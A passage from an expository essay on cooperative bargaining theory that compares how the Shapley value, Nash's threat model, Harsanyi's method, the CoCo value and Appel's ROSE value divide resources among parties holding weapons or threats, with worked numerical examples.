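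An exact copy of an agent would be fairly easy to recognise, but an agent could also create successors that look different and share its goal. The parties can avoid having to recognise them by deciding, before the talks, whose consent counts. A's copy gained a share only because B and C needed its permission. If each party can use its own holdings, or if consent belongs to the three original owners, any copies A makes will have to share A's portion.

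### Where the equality comes from

The symmetry axiom gives interchangeable parties equal shares, but it doesn't show that bargaining would produce them. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, those parties get equal shares on average because they have equal chances of making an offer. Suppose instead that the procedure picks A as proposer half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, and that all three must consent to using 90 units. If a refused proposer always leaves, the others would get nothing after a refusal, so whoever proposes keeps all 90 units. A then expects 45, and B and C expect 22.5 each. These averages are the same for any value of ρ, the chance that a refused proposer stays, below 1. An agent that could respond faster or control the channel of communication might not accept equal chances.

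The parties have to agree on what counts as a party and which differences matter, even if a defender is right that every division rule needs a starting point and that equality is the natural one when nothing distinguishes the parties. An agent acting for a billion people counts as one party, as does an agent that wants staples. Some people would also say that an AI's makers have earned a share by creating it. The Shapley value can give them one only if they are counted as players and v assigns some coalition a higher value with them than without them.

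### What the other parties do in the meantime

To define a coalition's worth fully, we must specify what everyone outside it is doing. Suppose B can make 30 units alone if A and C also work separately, but only 24 if A and C join forces and buy up the cheap energy. A and C don't intend to hurt B, but v(B) is 30 or 24 depending on what B expects them to do. With three parties, using 24 instead of 30 lowers B's Shapley value by 2 units and raises A's and C's by 1 each.

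Shapley defines a coalition's value, v, as what it can guarantee itself, which here is 24. But if A could also destroy everything B has, B could guarantee itself nothing, so v(B) would be 0 even if A would ruin itself by doing so. For this reason, Shapley restricted the definition to cases where carrying out the worst threats would barely harm the threatener. For more harmful threats, he referred to a modified v by John Harsanyi. In *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2010), proposers commit to threats as part of the bargaining.

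Side effects also weaken the link between the Shapley value and actual bargaining. McQuillin and Sugden (2016), in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, derive the value from another bargaining game, but their derivation requires ruling out certain beneficial side effects between coalitions. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, studies bargaining with randomly chosen proposers, where a coalition's payoff can depend on how the other parties group themselves. The proposer tends to have a large advantage, and parties in identical positions aren't always treated equally.

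## What the power to destroy is worth when threats count

The Shapley value is based on what each coalition can guarantee itself, so it gives an agent more for having a threat, even one that would ruin that agent if carried out. If A and B hold 30 units each and A has a device that would destroy all 60, the Shapley value gives A 45 units and B 15.

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) presents a model that also includes what the threatener would lose by carrying out a threat. Under this model, this device is worth nothing to A, and each party keeps 30 units. Harsanyi extended the model to three or more parties in 1963.

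### Threats first, bargaining second

In Nash's model, each party first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if the two fail to agree. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. The parties then bargain as in Nash's 1950 theory, so with linear utilities they maximize their total utility and split the surplus equally.

Let R be the best total, and let the threats leave A with d₁ and B with d₂. A's share is

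d₁ + (R − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (R + d₁ − d₂)/2,

and B's share is (R − d₁ + d₂)/2. Choi (2021), in *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory*, gets the same result by noting that A won't take less than d₁ or get more than R − d₂. The equal split is the midpoint between these two amounts.

Only the difference d₁ − d₂ affects the shares, so A chooses its threat to maximize this difference and B chooses its threat to minimize it. This is a zero-sum game, since one party's gain is the other's loss. By the minimax theorem, every finite game of this kind has a value, here called D. A can guarantee a difference of at least D, and B can keep it from exceeding D. A's share is therefore (R + D)/2 and B's is (R − D)/2.

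Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that the major theories of bargaining and arbitration all give these shares when parties can pay each other. They call the result the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, because it comes from splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both parties receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the largest total. In the competitive part, each receives half of its lead over the other. A's share is R/2 from the first part plus D/2 from the second.

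The threats don't have to be hostile. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example in which two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they can sell 100. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2. If they choose the same place, they split the demand equally. Their total earnings are highest, at $240, if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. Without an agreement, both would go to the beach and earn $50 and $100, so D is −50. The first seller's share is (240 − 50)/2 = $95 and the second's is $145. Since the first earns only $40 at the airport, the second pays it $55 to stay there.

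Both sellers would have gone to the beach for their own benefit. In the model, this ordinary competition counts the same as a threat to burn down the other seller's stand.

### Two parties and one weapon

Now let A hold a units and B hold b, with nothing to gain from pooling, so that R = a + b. If A can destroy B's holdings at no cost, it can choose between a difference of a − b, by leaving them alone, and a difference of a, by destroying them. It picks the second as its threat, so D = a, and A's share is

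(a + b + a)/2 = a + b/2.

B keeps b/2, half of its holdings. Under A's threat, B loses those holdings if the two don't agree, and A gets none of them. The holdings are therefore surplus from agreement, which Nash's model splits equally. If A could also make a final offer, then by backward induction it could take nearly everything.

If destroying B's holdings costs A an amount c, the threat produces a difference of a − c. This is better for A than a − b as long as c is less than b, and A's share is then

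(a + b + a − c)/2 = a + (b − c)/2.

A gains half the amount by which B's loss from the threatened destruction would exceed A's own. If A would lose at least as much as B, the threat gains it nothing. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a page on how threats work, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can destroy all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. Under Nash's model she could get $4,750. In the earlier example, A could destroy B's 30 units by giving up 1 of its own and demanded 12 units. Under the model it would get 14.5.

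If utility is linear and each unit costs the same amount to destroy, threatening half of B's holdings gains A half as much as threatening all of them, so A threatens either everything or nothing. By the same formula, if B makes 10 of its units indestructible, it keeps 5 more units, so it should be willing to spend up to half a unit to protect each one.

If A uses a device that destroys both parties' holdings, it loses everything it has, so c = a. If A has less than B, its share is a + (b − a)/2 = (a + b)/2, an equal split. If A has at least as much as B, it would lose at least as much as B by using the device, so A gains nothing from the threat. All of these formulas assume that destroyed units are gone. A party that could take units instead of destroying them might prefer to fight.

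If each party can destroy the other's holdings without using up any of its own, each does best by committing to do so if talks fail, whatever the other does. Both would then be left with nothing if they didn't agree, so they split the total equally, however much each started with. The table applies these rules to a case where A holds 50 units and B holds 10.

| Power to destroy at no extra cost | A's share | B's share |
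|---|---|---|
| Nobody has any | 50 | 10 |
| A can destroy B's holdings | 55 | 5 |
| B can destroy A's holdings | 25 | 35 |
| Each can destroy the other's holdings | 30 | 30 |
| A has a device that destroys everything | 50 | 10 |
| B has a device that destroys everything | 30 | 30 |

The same weapon is worth 5 units to A and 25 to B, because A has five times as much to lose. B can do nearly as well with a weapon that would also ruin B as with one that would leave B's holdings intact.

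### Why an arbitrator might agree

One can accept these shares without believing that the parties exchange threats. Kalai and Kalai show that an arbitrator who accepts five conditions has to award them. The division must be efficient. Giving a party another option must never lower its share (monotonicity). A party that is ahead in every possible outcome must not end up behind (payoff dominance). Adding a constant to a party's payoff in every outcome must add the same constant to its share (shift invariance). Finally, adding an option equivalent to a mixture of existing ones must not change the shares.

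The proof is easy to follow in a small case where A and B hold 30 units each, A can destroy B's holdings without using up any of its own, and B can't do anything to A.

1. Give B a new option that produces 45 for A and 15 for B whatever A does. The best total is still 60. By monotonicity B's share can't fall, so A's share can't rise.
2. Take away A's option of leaving B's holdings alone. By monotonicity, A's share again can't rise.
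3. A can now only destroy, and B can choose between the outcomes (30, 0) and (45, 15). A is 30 units ahead in both. By shift invariance and payoff dominance, A's share must be at least 30 more than B's. Because the shares add up to 60, A gets at least 45.
4. A's share didn't rise in the first two steps, so it was at least 45 in the original game.

A similar argument shows that B gets at least 15. Anyone who thinks B should keep all 30 units therefore has to reject one of the conditions. Monotonicity is a good candidate. Kalai and Kalai defend it on the grounds that an arbitrator naturally wants to reward parties for revealing more options, or at least not to punish them, because this helps maximise the total. But a weapon adds nothing to the total, so this reason doesn't apply to weapons. Critics of such rules also complain that they reward building weapons.

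### Three or more parties

With three parties, A might threaten B and C separately, or A and B might threaten C together. Harsanyi's method considers every such division into two sides. For a coalition S, let D(S) be the largest lead in total payoff that S can guarantee itself over everyone else when each side acts as one. One side's lead is the negative of the other's, so D(S) is the negative of D for the parties outside S. For the full group, D is the best total R.

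If S bargained with all the others as a block, Nash's model would give it (R + D(S))/2. Lim (2021), in *Hodge Theoretic Reward Allocation for Generalized Cooperative Games on Graphs*, shows that using this amount as the worth of S and then taking the Shapley value gives Harsanyi's division. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, found a more direct formula. With n parties, the share of party i is

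xᵢ = Σ [(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!] × D(S),

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains i, and s is the number of parties in S. With three parties, the weight is 1/3 for i alone, 1/6 for each pair that includes i, and 1/3 for the full group. With two parties, both weights are 1/2, and the formula gives the CoCo value.

Kohlberg and Neyman also proved that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms, four of which correspond to Shapley's. Under the fifth, balanced threats, everyone gets zero if D(S) is zero for every coalition, including the full group. In an earlier version, *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017), Kohlberg and Neyman used a stronger axiom that is easier to interpret. Under that axiom, all parties get the same amount if no coalition short of the full group can guarantee itself a lead over the others.

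The axiom replaces payoff dominance, which Kohlberg and Neyman consider unreasonable with more than two players. They motivate the axiom with the example of a public official who might be able to shift rewards between people. An official who can't shift anything should get nothing in bribes. The stronger version of the axiom also requires that a party holding 50 units and a party holding 10 get equal shares if threats can cancel every lead.

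### The example with 90 units

A, B and C again hold 30 units each and gain nothing by pooling them. The table gives D for each coalition in four situations. The only loss from using a weapon is what it destroys. In the second and fourth situations, the weapons' owners can choose whom to hit.

| Coalition | No weapons | A can destroy the others' holdings | A's device destroys everything | Everyone can destroy everyone else's holdings |
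|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −30 | −60 | −30 | 0 |
| C | −30 | −60 | −30 | 0 |
| A and B | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| A and C | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| B and C | 30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Without weapons, A alone is 30 units behind the other two, and any pair is 30 units ahead of the third party. The formula therefore gives each party −10 + 5 + 5 + 30 = 30 units.

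In the second situation, A can leave the others with nothing and keep its own 30, so D(A) is 30. If A and B act together, they have 60 and can leave C with nothing. A's share is 30/3 + (60 + 60)/6 + 90/3 = 60. B and C each get −60/3 + (60 − 30)/6 + 90/3 = 15. A therefore takes half of what each of the others had, the same fraction it would take from a single victim.

The device in the third situation destroys A's holdings too. If A is alone, setting off the device turns a deficit of 30 into a tie. If A is paired with B or C, the pair is already ahead, so the device would only hurt the pair. A gets 0/3 + (30 + 30)/6 + 90/3 = 40, and B and C get −30/3 + (30 + 0)/6 + 90/3 = 25 each. These shares match an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, in which each party starts with 1 unit and the shares are 8/6, 5/6 and 5/6.

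The same device is worth nothing to A against one equally rich opponent. Against two, it would destroy 60 of their units and 30 of A's. This difference matters because Harsanyi's method allows B and C to face A as a single side. If Nash's equal split were applied directly to the three parties, all of whom would be left with nothing if they failed to agree, each would get 30. Anyone who doubts that B and C would ever act together therefore has a reason to doubt the extra 10 units that Harsanyi's method gives A.

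When everyone can destroy everyone else's holdings, any two opposing sides can reduce each other to nothing. So every D except the last is zero, and each party gets 90/3 = 30. This matches what they started with only because their holdings were equal. If A, B and C had started with 50, 30 and 10 units, they would still get 30 each. The split would also be the same if using any of the resource required everyone's consent.

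### How the split changes as more parties arm

When parties can destroy particular holdings at no cost, additivity makes the split quick to find. Each party's holdings can be treated as a separate game. The holdings survive only if the owner and everyone able to destroy them cooperate, so the formula divides the holdings equally among those parties.

If only A is armed, A and B split B's 30 units equally, A and C split C's equally, and A keeps its own. A ends up with 60, and B and C with 15 each. If B gets the same weapon, A and B split both of their holdings equally, and all three agents split C's 30 units equally. A and B then get 15 + 15 + 10 = 40 each, and C gets 10. If C also gets the weapon, everyone is back to 30.

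B therefore gains 25 units by arming second, which takes 20 from A and 5 from C. C gains 20 by arming third. If each weapon costs 5 units, B and C still have good reason to buy one, although each of the three would have had 5 more units if nobody had bought any.

A weapon is worth less if A can't aim it. Suppose A can destroy B's and C's holdings only together. If A and B formed an alliance and used the weapon against C, they would also destroy B's 30 units, so the alliance would gain nothing by using it. D(A) is still 30, but D for each pair containing A falls from 60 to 30, and the split is 50, 20 and 20. A's ability to spare one agent while threatening the other is therefore worth 10 of the 30 units it gains from an aimed weapon.

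A gains more from an aimed weapon than from a device that destroys everything, and the difference grows with the number of victims. With an aimed weapon, A takes half of every other party's holdings. With a device that destroys everything, A gets 45 of 120 units if there are four parties with 30 each, and 90 of 300 if there are ten. As the number of parties grows, A's share approaches a quarter of the total, and each of the others gives up about a quarter of its holdings.

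Kohlberg and Neyman find the same difference between two kinds of corrupt official. An official who can approve or reject each of many equally valuable projects separately can extract half their value, while one who can only approve or reject them all together can extract about a quarter. Two officials can extract about 42% between them if both must approve, but only about 8% if either one's approval is enough, because people can turn to whichever is more cooperative.

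The same model can measure deterrence. Suppose the single official faces an expected punishment worth a fraction c of the lost output for rejecting the projects without a good reason. Kohlberg and Neyman show that the official's share falls by a factor of (1 − c)². An expected punishment worth half the lost output therefore cuts the share from about 25% to about 6%, even though the official never carries out the threat.

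Shapley's original definition gives A 60 of the 90 units whether A has an aimed weapon or the device that destroys everything, because every group of agents can guarantee itself the same amount in both cases. In another example, from Kohlberg and Neyman, two firms can each flood a market and leave the other with no profit. The low-cost firm would make 100 as a monopolist, and the other would make 80. The Shapley value divides the best total, 100, equally. Harsanyi's rule gives the low-cost firm 60 and the other 40, because flooding the market hurts a firm more if its costs are higher.

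### Destroying one's own holdings to resist a tax

A party can also threaten to destroy what it owns. In *Power and Taxes* (1977), Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz used Harsanyi's method to study a large population in which any majority can tax the minority as it likes, but anyone can destroy their own endowment instead of letting others have it. When utility is linear, the result is a 50% tax whose proceeds everyone shares equally.

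The formula for three parties gives the same answer. Let A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 10 units, and let any two of them be able to take everything the third has. If B and C turn against A, A's best threat is to destroy its 50 units, which leaves B and C with their own 40. D(A) is therefore −40. By the same reasoning, D(B) is −60 and D(C) is −80, while D is 80 for A and B, 60 for A and C, and 40 for B and C. The shares are

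- A: −40/3 + (80 + 60)/6 + 90/3 = 40
- B: −60/3 + (80 + 40)/6 + 90/3 = 30
- C: −80/3 + (60 + 40)/6 + 90/3 = 20.

Each party keeps half of its own holdings and gets 15 units, a third of the 45 that the tax collects. If nobody could destroy their own holdings, any pair could secure all 90 units. All three parties would then be in the same position and get 30 each, which amounts to a 100% tax. Being able to destroy its own property therefore saves A 10 units, even though doing so would leave A with nothing.

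As with an aimed weapon, the party that holds a resource here loses half of it to those with power over it, but for a different reason. B and C could take all 50 of A's units, but they have a reason to settle for less because A threatens to destroy the units.

### Commitment and the temptation to return

The model assumes that parties will carry out their threats, even though Alice would save $500 by not destroying Bob's money after talks failed. Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge that such a threat has no effect on the outcome under purely competitive analysis, such as backward induction. Their model applies if the threatening party can bind itself, for example with a program that the other party can inspect and that sets off the device automatically.

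A continuing relationship may make it easier to commit to threats, because a party that expects to meet the same opponent again has more to lose by backing down. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) studies parties who interact indefinitely and can write contracts, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's two-stage game.

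But if A and B deal with each other repeatedly, A must also commit not to repeat the threat. Suppose B has 30 units and gives A 15 to keep the rest. If A still has its weapon, the same calculation gives it 7.5 of the remaining 15 units, then 3.75 of what is left, and so on until B has almost nothing. The agreement could prevent this by, for instance, requiring A to dismantle the weapon.

The theory is also more complicated when a game has several stages. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) extends Harsanyi's rule to games in which earlier actions affect what the players can do later. One version measures each coalition's threats over the whole future, while the other applies the rule again at every step. The two versions always give the same shares for two players but can give different shares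 for three or more, so agents that all accept Harsanyi's rule could still disagree about the division.

### Hidden weapons and limited means

The parties also need to know what everyone can do, though shared uncertainty is easy to handle when utility is linear. If A and B both believe that A's weapon has a 50% chance of working, A threatens 15 of B's 30 units on average and gains 7.5 units instead of 15.

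A's threat is harder to value if only A knows whether its weapon works. A wants B to believe that it works either way, so B can't safely take A's word for it. Kalai and Kalai extend the CoCo value to private information, but their method for implementing it requires facts that everyone can check after the game, such as the weather. If the parties reach an agreement, A never uses the weapon, so B may never find out whether it works. AI agents that can inspect each other's code and equipment might have less of a problem, if they could be sure the inspection covered everything.

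The formulas also assume that the victim has enough to hand over whatever they require. A threat to destroy B's holdings can never make B lose more than it has, but other threats can do greater harm. Suppose A and C hold 30 units each and, by spending 10 units, A can do something that C would give up 90 units to prevent. Under the formula, A should gain (90 − 10)/2 = 40 units, which is 10 more than C has. Under Nash's solution, C would hand over everything. An agent that cares about human welfare could face threats like this if other agents can use few resources to create things it considers very bad.

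### If agreement sometimes fails

In the model, parties always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat and nothing is lost. Mistakes, bluffs and incompatible demands can prevent a deal in practice, and some parties bear more of that risk than others.

If A has an aimed weapon and loses nothing by using it, A gets 60 units if talks succeed and still has 30 if they fail. A therefore never does worse than it would have without making a threat. B and C get 15 units each if talks succeed and nothing if they fail. If the chance of failure is 10%, A expects 57 units, B and C expect 13.5 each, and 6 of the 90 units are lost on average.

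The device that destroys everything also puts A's own units at risk. A keeps 30 units if it leaves the device alone. If it makes the threat, it gets 40 units if talks succeed and nothing if they fail, so it should make the threat only if it believes the chance of failure is below 25%.

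## Division rules that give threats no weight

If a division rule gives agents more for being able to make threats, each agent can gain by finding new ways to hurt the others. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, made this complaint about the CoCo value in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of a series of posts called *Unifying Bargaining*. Suppose Alice invents something that would do her no good but that Bob would pay $1,000 to avoid. The invention puts her $1,000 further ahead in a contest of mutual harm, so the CoCo value raises her share by $500, even if she never uses it.

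Appel also finds the disagreement point behind the CoCo value suspicious. Alice picks her threat only because she expects Bob to split the surplus with her afterwards. If talks sometimes failed, she might wish she had picked a different threat. Appel thinks Bob should take a disagreement point seriously only if Alice would choose the same action even with no prospect of a deal.

### The axiom to give up

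The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of five conditions, so any other rule must break at least one of them. Appel drops monotonicity, the condition that giving an agent an extra option never lowers that agent's share. Nash had assumed monotonicity in 1953, as Treutlein (2023) explains in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

The game of Chicken shows why one might drop monotonicity. As before, each driver loses 100 in a crash, and a driver who swerves alone loses 1 while the other gains 5. Suppose one of the cars was built without a steering wheel. The other driver can only swerve or crash, so a sensible driver swerves, and the driver who can't steer gets 5. If that car had a steering wheel, the other driver could reasonably insist on a coin toss to decide who swerves. Each would then get 2 on average, so having the steering wheel would leave its owner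 3 worse off. Kalai and Kalai, who defend monotonicity as a principle for arbitrators, accept that extra options can hurt their owner when parties act independently.

The CoCo value satisfies monotonicity in this game, but it does so by giving each driver 2 even when one of them can't steer. The driver who can steer can threaten to crash, which would leave both at −100 and neither ahead, so the CoCo value splits the best total of 4 equally. The driver who can't steer therefore has to transfer 3 to the other, who would have swerved anyway.

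Appel traces the problem to a step in the proof that the conditions require the CoCo value. In the example where A can destroy B's 30 units, the proof removes A's option of leaving them alone and concludes from monotonicity that this can't have raised A's share. B might well pay a lot to an agent that some accident of nature had forced to destroy B's holdings, but it doesn't follow that B should pay an agent that could leave them alone.

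Dropping a different condition can give threats even more weight. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) describes a value that satisfies monotonicity but not payoff dominance, the condition that a party ahead in every outcome must not end up behind. This value splits the best total equally after adjusting for how much each party can guarantee itself. For two parties it matches the Shapley value, so it also gives A a larger share for having a device that would ruin both sides.

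### Could an agent choose to carry out the threat?

One of Appel's readers defended the CoCo value by arguing that an agent that can choose its policy freely can choose to drive straight ahead whenever talks fail. If its opponent can predict this, the policy may get the agent a better deal, so the agent has a reason to adopt it. The reader therefore considered the car without a steering wheel a realistic comparison, since an agent can put itself in the same position. The reader added that whether a threat is called "not credible" depends on what the agent would prefer after talks have failed, but under logical decision theory, agents choose their policies before that point.

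This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that rational agents never carry out threats. But the target can choose its policy too, and always driving straight is disastrous against an opponent that never gives in. As with two logical agents in the ultimatum game, the argument doesn't determine which agent can commit first. Treutlein thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and therefore shouldn't measure their gains from a disagreement point that an opponent chose in order to coerce them.

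In one of Treutlein's examples, a threat leaves its target worse off than if the two players had never negotiated. The players get 3 each if both do what is best for themselves, and can get 4 each by cooperating. One of them can also give up 1 to make the other lose 6. Under Nash's threat model, the target ends up with 2.5, or only 1.5 if the players can pay each other.

The same reader suggested setting the disagreement point at what actually happens when talks break down. The parties would then know that the deal was better than the real alternative. But parties who always reach a deal never find out what the alternative was, so they would have to estimate it from negotiations that failed.

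### A disagreement point where each side suits itself

Appel's first proposal was to use a correlated equilibrium as the disagreement point and then split the surplus equally. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal suggests an action to each party, and neither can gain by ignoring it. For example, two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves and who goes straight. The driver chosen to swerve loses 1 by swerving and 100 by going straight, while the other gets 5 by going straight and 0 by swerving.

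Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Appel preferred the broader set, correlated equilibria, for two practical reasons. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and a computer can find a correlated equilibrium quickly, while finding a Nash equilibrium can take far too long.

This proposal removes most of the reward for weapons. If A would lose 1 unit by destroying B's 30, A wouldn't do it for its own sake. The disagreement point is then 30 for each, and B keeps all 30 of its units. But if A would lose nothing by using the weapon, A doesn't care whether it destroys B's units. Destroying any number of them, from none to all 30, is then an equilibrium, so B's share can be anything from 15 to 30.

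Most games have many equilibria, and the choice among them can matter a great deal. In Chicken, one equilibrium is for the first driver always to go straight and the second always to swerve. That already produces the best total, so there is no surplus to split and the drivers get 5 and −1. Starting from the coin toss instead, they get 2 each. A reader suggested that the parties could bargain over which equilibrium to use. That negotiation would also need a disagreement point, although the regress might be harmless if each round left less to argue about.

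With three or more parties, a coalition's worth also becomes unclear. To calculate the worth of B and C together, we have to make an assumption about what A does and, if there are several outsiders, about whether they act together or separately. Appel found no principled way to choose these assumptions.

Treutlein, modelling cooperation between agents too far apart to communicate, found that a selfish equilibrium can even make agreement impossible. Suppose B and C get 5 each by pursuing their own goals, which happens to give A 15. If B and C cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and A gets only 5. The best total for all three is 29. If A insists on at least 15, B and C can have at most 14 between them, but they could get 16 by ignoring A, so no division satisfies everyone.

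Treutlein's alternative assumes that if a party is left out, the others may make whatever efficient deals suit them, even if those deals are bad for it, but won't harm it on purpose. This lowers A's disagreement payoff from 15 to 5, which makes a deal possible.

### The ROSE value when only one party can act

In 2022, Appel proposed the ROSE value, which doesn't require anyone to choose among equilibria. It is easiest to understand when Bob alone chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob has three options.

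| Bob's option | Bob gets | Alice gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Cooperative | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Harmful | 35 | −50 | −15 |

Left to himself, Bob would take the selfish option. Alice can offer him 21, plus a cent to break the tie, if he takes the cooperative option instead. Bob then has 41 and Alice has 39. In general, Bob gets the most he could earn for himself, and Alice gets the rest of the best total:

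Bob's share = max U_B, and Alice's share = max (U_A + U_B) − max U_B,

where U_A and U_B are their payoffs before any payment, and each maximum is over Bob's options.

Two other rules give very different results.

| Rule | Bob's share | Alice's share |
|---|---|---|
| ROSE value | 41 | 39 |
| Equal split of the surplus over Bob's selfish choice | 60.5 | 19.5 |
| CoCo value | 82.5 | −2.5 |

The CoCo value gives Bob so much because the harmful option puts him 85 ahead of Alice. Without that option, he could get at most 41 ahead, and the CoCo value would also give him 60.5. The power to hurt Alice is therefore worth 22 to him, and it leaves her with less than the 0 she would have if Bob did what he liked best.

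The equal split also ignores the harmful option, and it may seem fairer than the ROSE value because both parties share the gain from cooperating. Appel rejects it because a tiny change in Bob's preferences can have a huge effect. If the harmful option were worth 41.01 to Bob instead of 35, it would be his selfish choice, so his share would jump from 60.5 to about 85.5 and Alice's would fall to about −5.5. Bob would therefore have a strong reason to develop a slight taste for hurting Alice, or to pretend to have one. Under the ROSE value, the same change would earn him one cent.

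### Why five conditions require this division

Appel proved that when only Bob can act, the ROSE value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the best total.
- Maximin: each party gets at least what it can guarantee itself.
- Redundancy: a new option that only reproduces what existing options can do makes no difference.
- Threat resistance: the shares stay the same if the parties gain the power to destroy any amount of each other's payoffs at no cost, on top of whatever else they do.
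- Monotonicity for Bob: an extra option never lowers Bob's share.

Appel still accepts monotonicity for Bob because Alice has no options of her own to weigh against his. The proof resembles the one for the CoCo value but reaches a different conclusion because of threat resistance.

1. Suppose Bob has only the cooperative option and a button that gives him 41 and Alice 39. He can guarantee himself 41 by pressing it. Alice gets at least 39 whatever he does, unless she agrees to pay. The best total is 80, so their shares must be exactly 41 and 39.
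2. Let Bob also destroy any amount of either party's payoff. By threat resistance, the shares stay the same.
3. Add the selfish and harmful options. Bob could already produce the selfish result by pressing the button and destroying 39 of Alice's payoff. He could produce the harmful one by destroying 89 of hers and 6 of his own. By redundancy, the shares stay the same.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. Bob has lost options, so his share can't rise above 41. The selfish option still guarantees him 41, so his share can't fall either. By efficiency, Alice gets the other 39.

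Bob now has exactly the three options he started with. The same steps work for any other list of options, because he can always recreate a missing option by pressing the button and destroying something.

The CoCo value fails threat resistance. The equal split fails monotonicity for Bob, which is a more surprising fault. Suppose Bob had the button as well as his three options, and slightly preferred it to the selfish one. He would then press it out of self-interest. That would already produce the best total, leaving no surplus to split, so Bob would get 41 instead of 60.5. The equal split therefore gives him a reason to get rid of a button that would help Alice and do him no harm.

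### The baker's problem

Under the ROSE value, the party that acts gets none of the gain from cooperating. One of Appel's readers imagined a baker who has already baked bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. The bread is worth nothing to the baker, so Alice pays only one cent, and the baker never recovers the cost of the ingredients.

The baker can avoid this by phoning Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice is sure to want the bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying $2.02 if she does and nothing otherwise. The arrangement is more complicated if she might want the bread a lot or only a little, because each possible version of Alice would prefer that another version cover most of the cost. So the ROSE value can support production, but only if the parties agree on the price before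 anyone spends anything.

The result also depends on what counts as an action. Suppose a widget is worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer. If each side can only agree to the sale or refuse, and the rule sets any payment, the ROSE value puts the price at $5 and the buyer gets the whole gain. If each side can also name a price and refuse all others, the price is $9, halfway between the two values. Anyone applying the rule to a real sale has to decide which description is right, and the owner and the buyer will prefer different answers.

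### When both parties can act

If both parties can act, Appel works out the result with each party taking the initiative and averages the two. The party with the initiative commits to an action and assumes that the other will respond with whatever is best for itself. It then pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total. The other party then promises the party with the initiative the same amount for joining the best overall arrangement, and keeps the rest.

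The two hot-dog sellers provide an example. Each cell gives the first seller's earnings and then the second's.

| | Second at the airport | Second at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at the airport | $20, $40 | $40, $200 |
| First at the beach | $100, $80 | $50, $100 |

If the first seller has the initiative, it commits to the beach. The second would earn $100 by following and $80 at the airport, so the first can pay the second $20 to go to the airport and keep $80. The best total is $240, so if the first gets $80, the second gets $160. If the second has the initiative, it commits to the beach and pays the first $10 to go to the airport. The second then gets $190 and the first gets $50. On average, the first seller gets $65 and the second gets $175.

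Under the CoCo value, the two sellers would get $95 and $145. The ROSE value therefore gives different shares even when the sellers are only competing for customers, and here it favours the one that already earned more. Someone could object to threats and still think the first seller deserves the larger payment it gets under the CoCo value.

Let R be the best total, and let S_A and S_B be what A and B can each get when they have the initiative. Then A's share is

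(R + S_A − S_B)/2,

and B's is (R + S_B − S_A)/2. The CoCo value has the same form, with the lead in a contest of mutual harm in place of S_A − S_B. This substitution makes weapons worthless. If A destroys some of B's payoff whatever B does, the total falls by that amount, but so does the amount that A has to match to win B's cooperation, and S_A doesn't change.

When A and B hold 30 units each and A can destroy B's at no cost, S_A and S_B are both 30, so each party keeps 30. If A would gain 1 unit by destroying B's units, perhaps by selling the scrap, A gets 31 and B gets 29, whereas the CoCo value would give A 45.5. In Chicken, the ROSE value gives 5 to a driver who can't steer and 2 to one who can, so it violates monotonicity, as Appel thought a good rule should in this case.

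The ROSE values are also connected to Yudkowsky's advice never to let others profit from unfair demands. The first hot-dog seller might consider it fair to get $80 and leave $160 for the second, while the second might favor a split of $50 for the first and $190 for itself. If each capped the other's share at the amount it considered fair, the first would get $50 and the second $160. Splitting the remaining $30 equally gives the ROSE values of $65 and $175.

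Treating the party without the initiative as a simple maximiser is somewhat artificial, because a clever agent would announce a policy of its own to influence the first party's choice. Appel deliberately rules this out because, if the second party could announce a policy, the first would have a reason to commit to ignoring it, the second would have a reason to commit to punishing the first for ignoring it, and both would end up making the worst threats they can. Appel stops this regress at the only level where neither party is trying to extort the other.

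### Three or more parties

Appel first tried to extend the rule to more parties by Harsanyi's method, but found that this can give a party less than its maximin payoff. In Appel's example, the residents of a house share it with a bomb, which counts as a party. The bomb can explode and get 0 while everyone else loses everything, or it can not explode and lose $1. With nine residents, the method gives the bomb −$0.80 on average. The bomb explodes because it hasn't been paid enough to match the 0 that exploding guarantees.

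The final version puts the parties in a random order of initiative. Each party gives those behind it the least they would accept and claims whatever it adds to the group ahead of it. A party's ROSE value is its average payoff over all the orders, and the name stands for random-order surplus extraction. Everyone now gets at least their maximin payoff, and the rule satisfies counterparts of Shapley's four axioms.

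In the running example, the ROSE value gives A, B and C 30 units each whether none of them has a weapon, only A has one or all three do, so none of them would spend even one unit on a weapon of this kind. Harsanyi's rule would give A 60 units if only A were armed.

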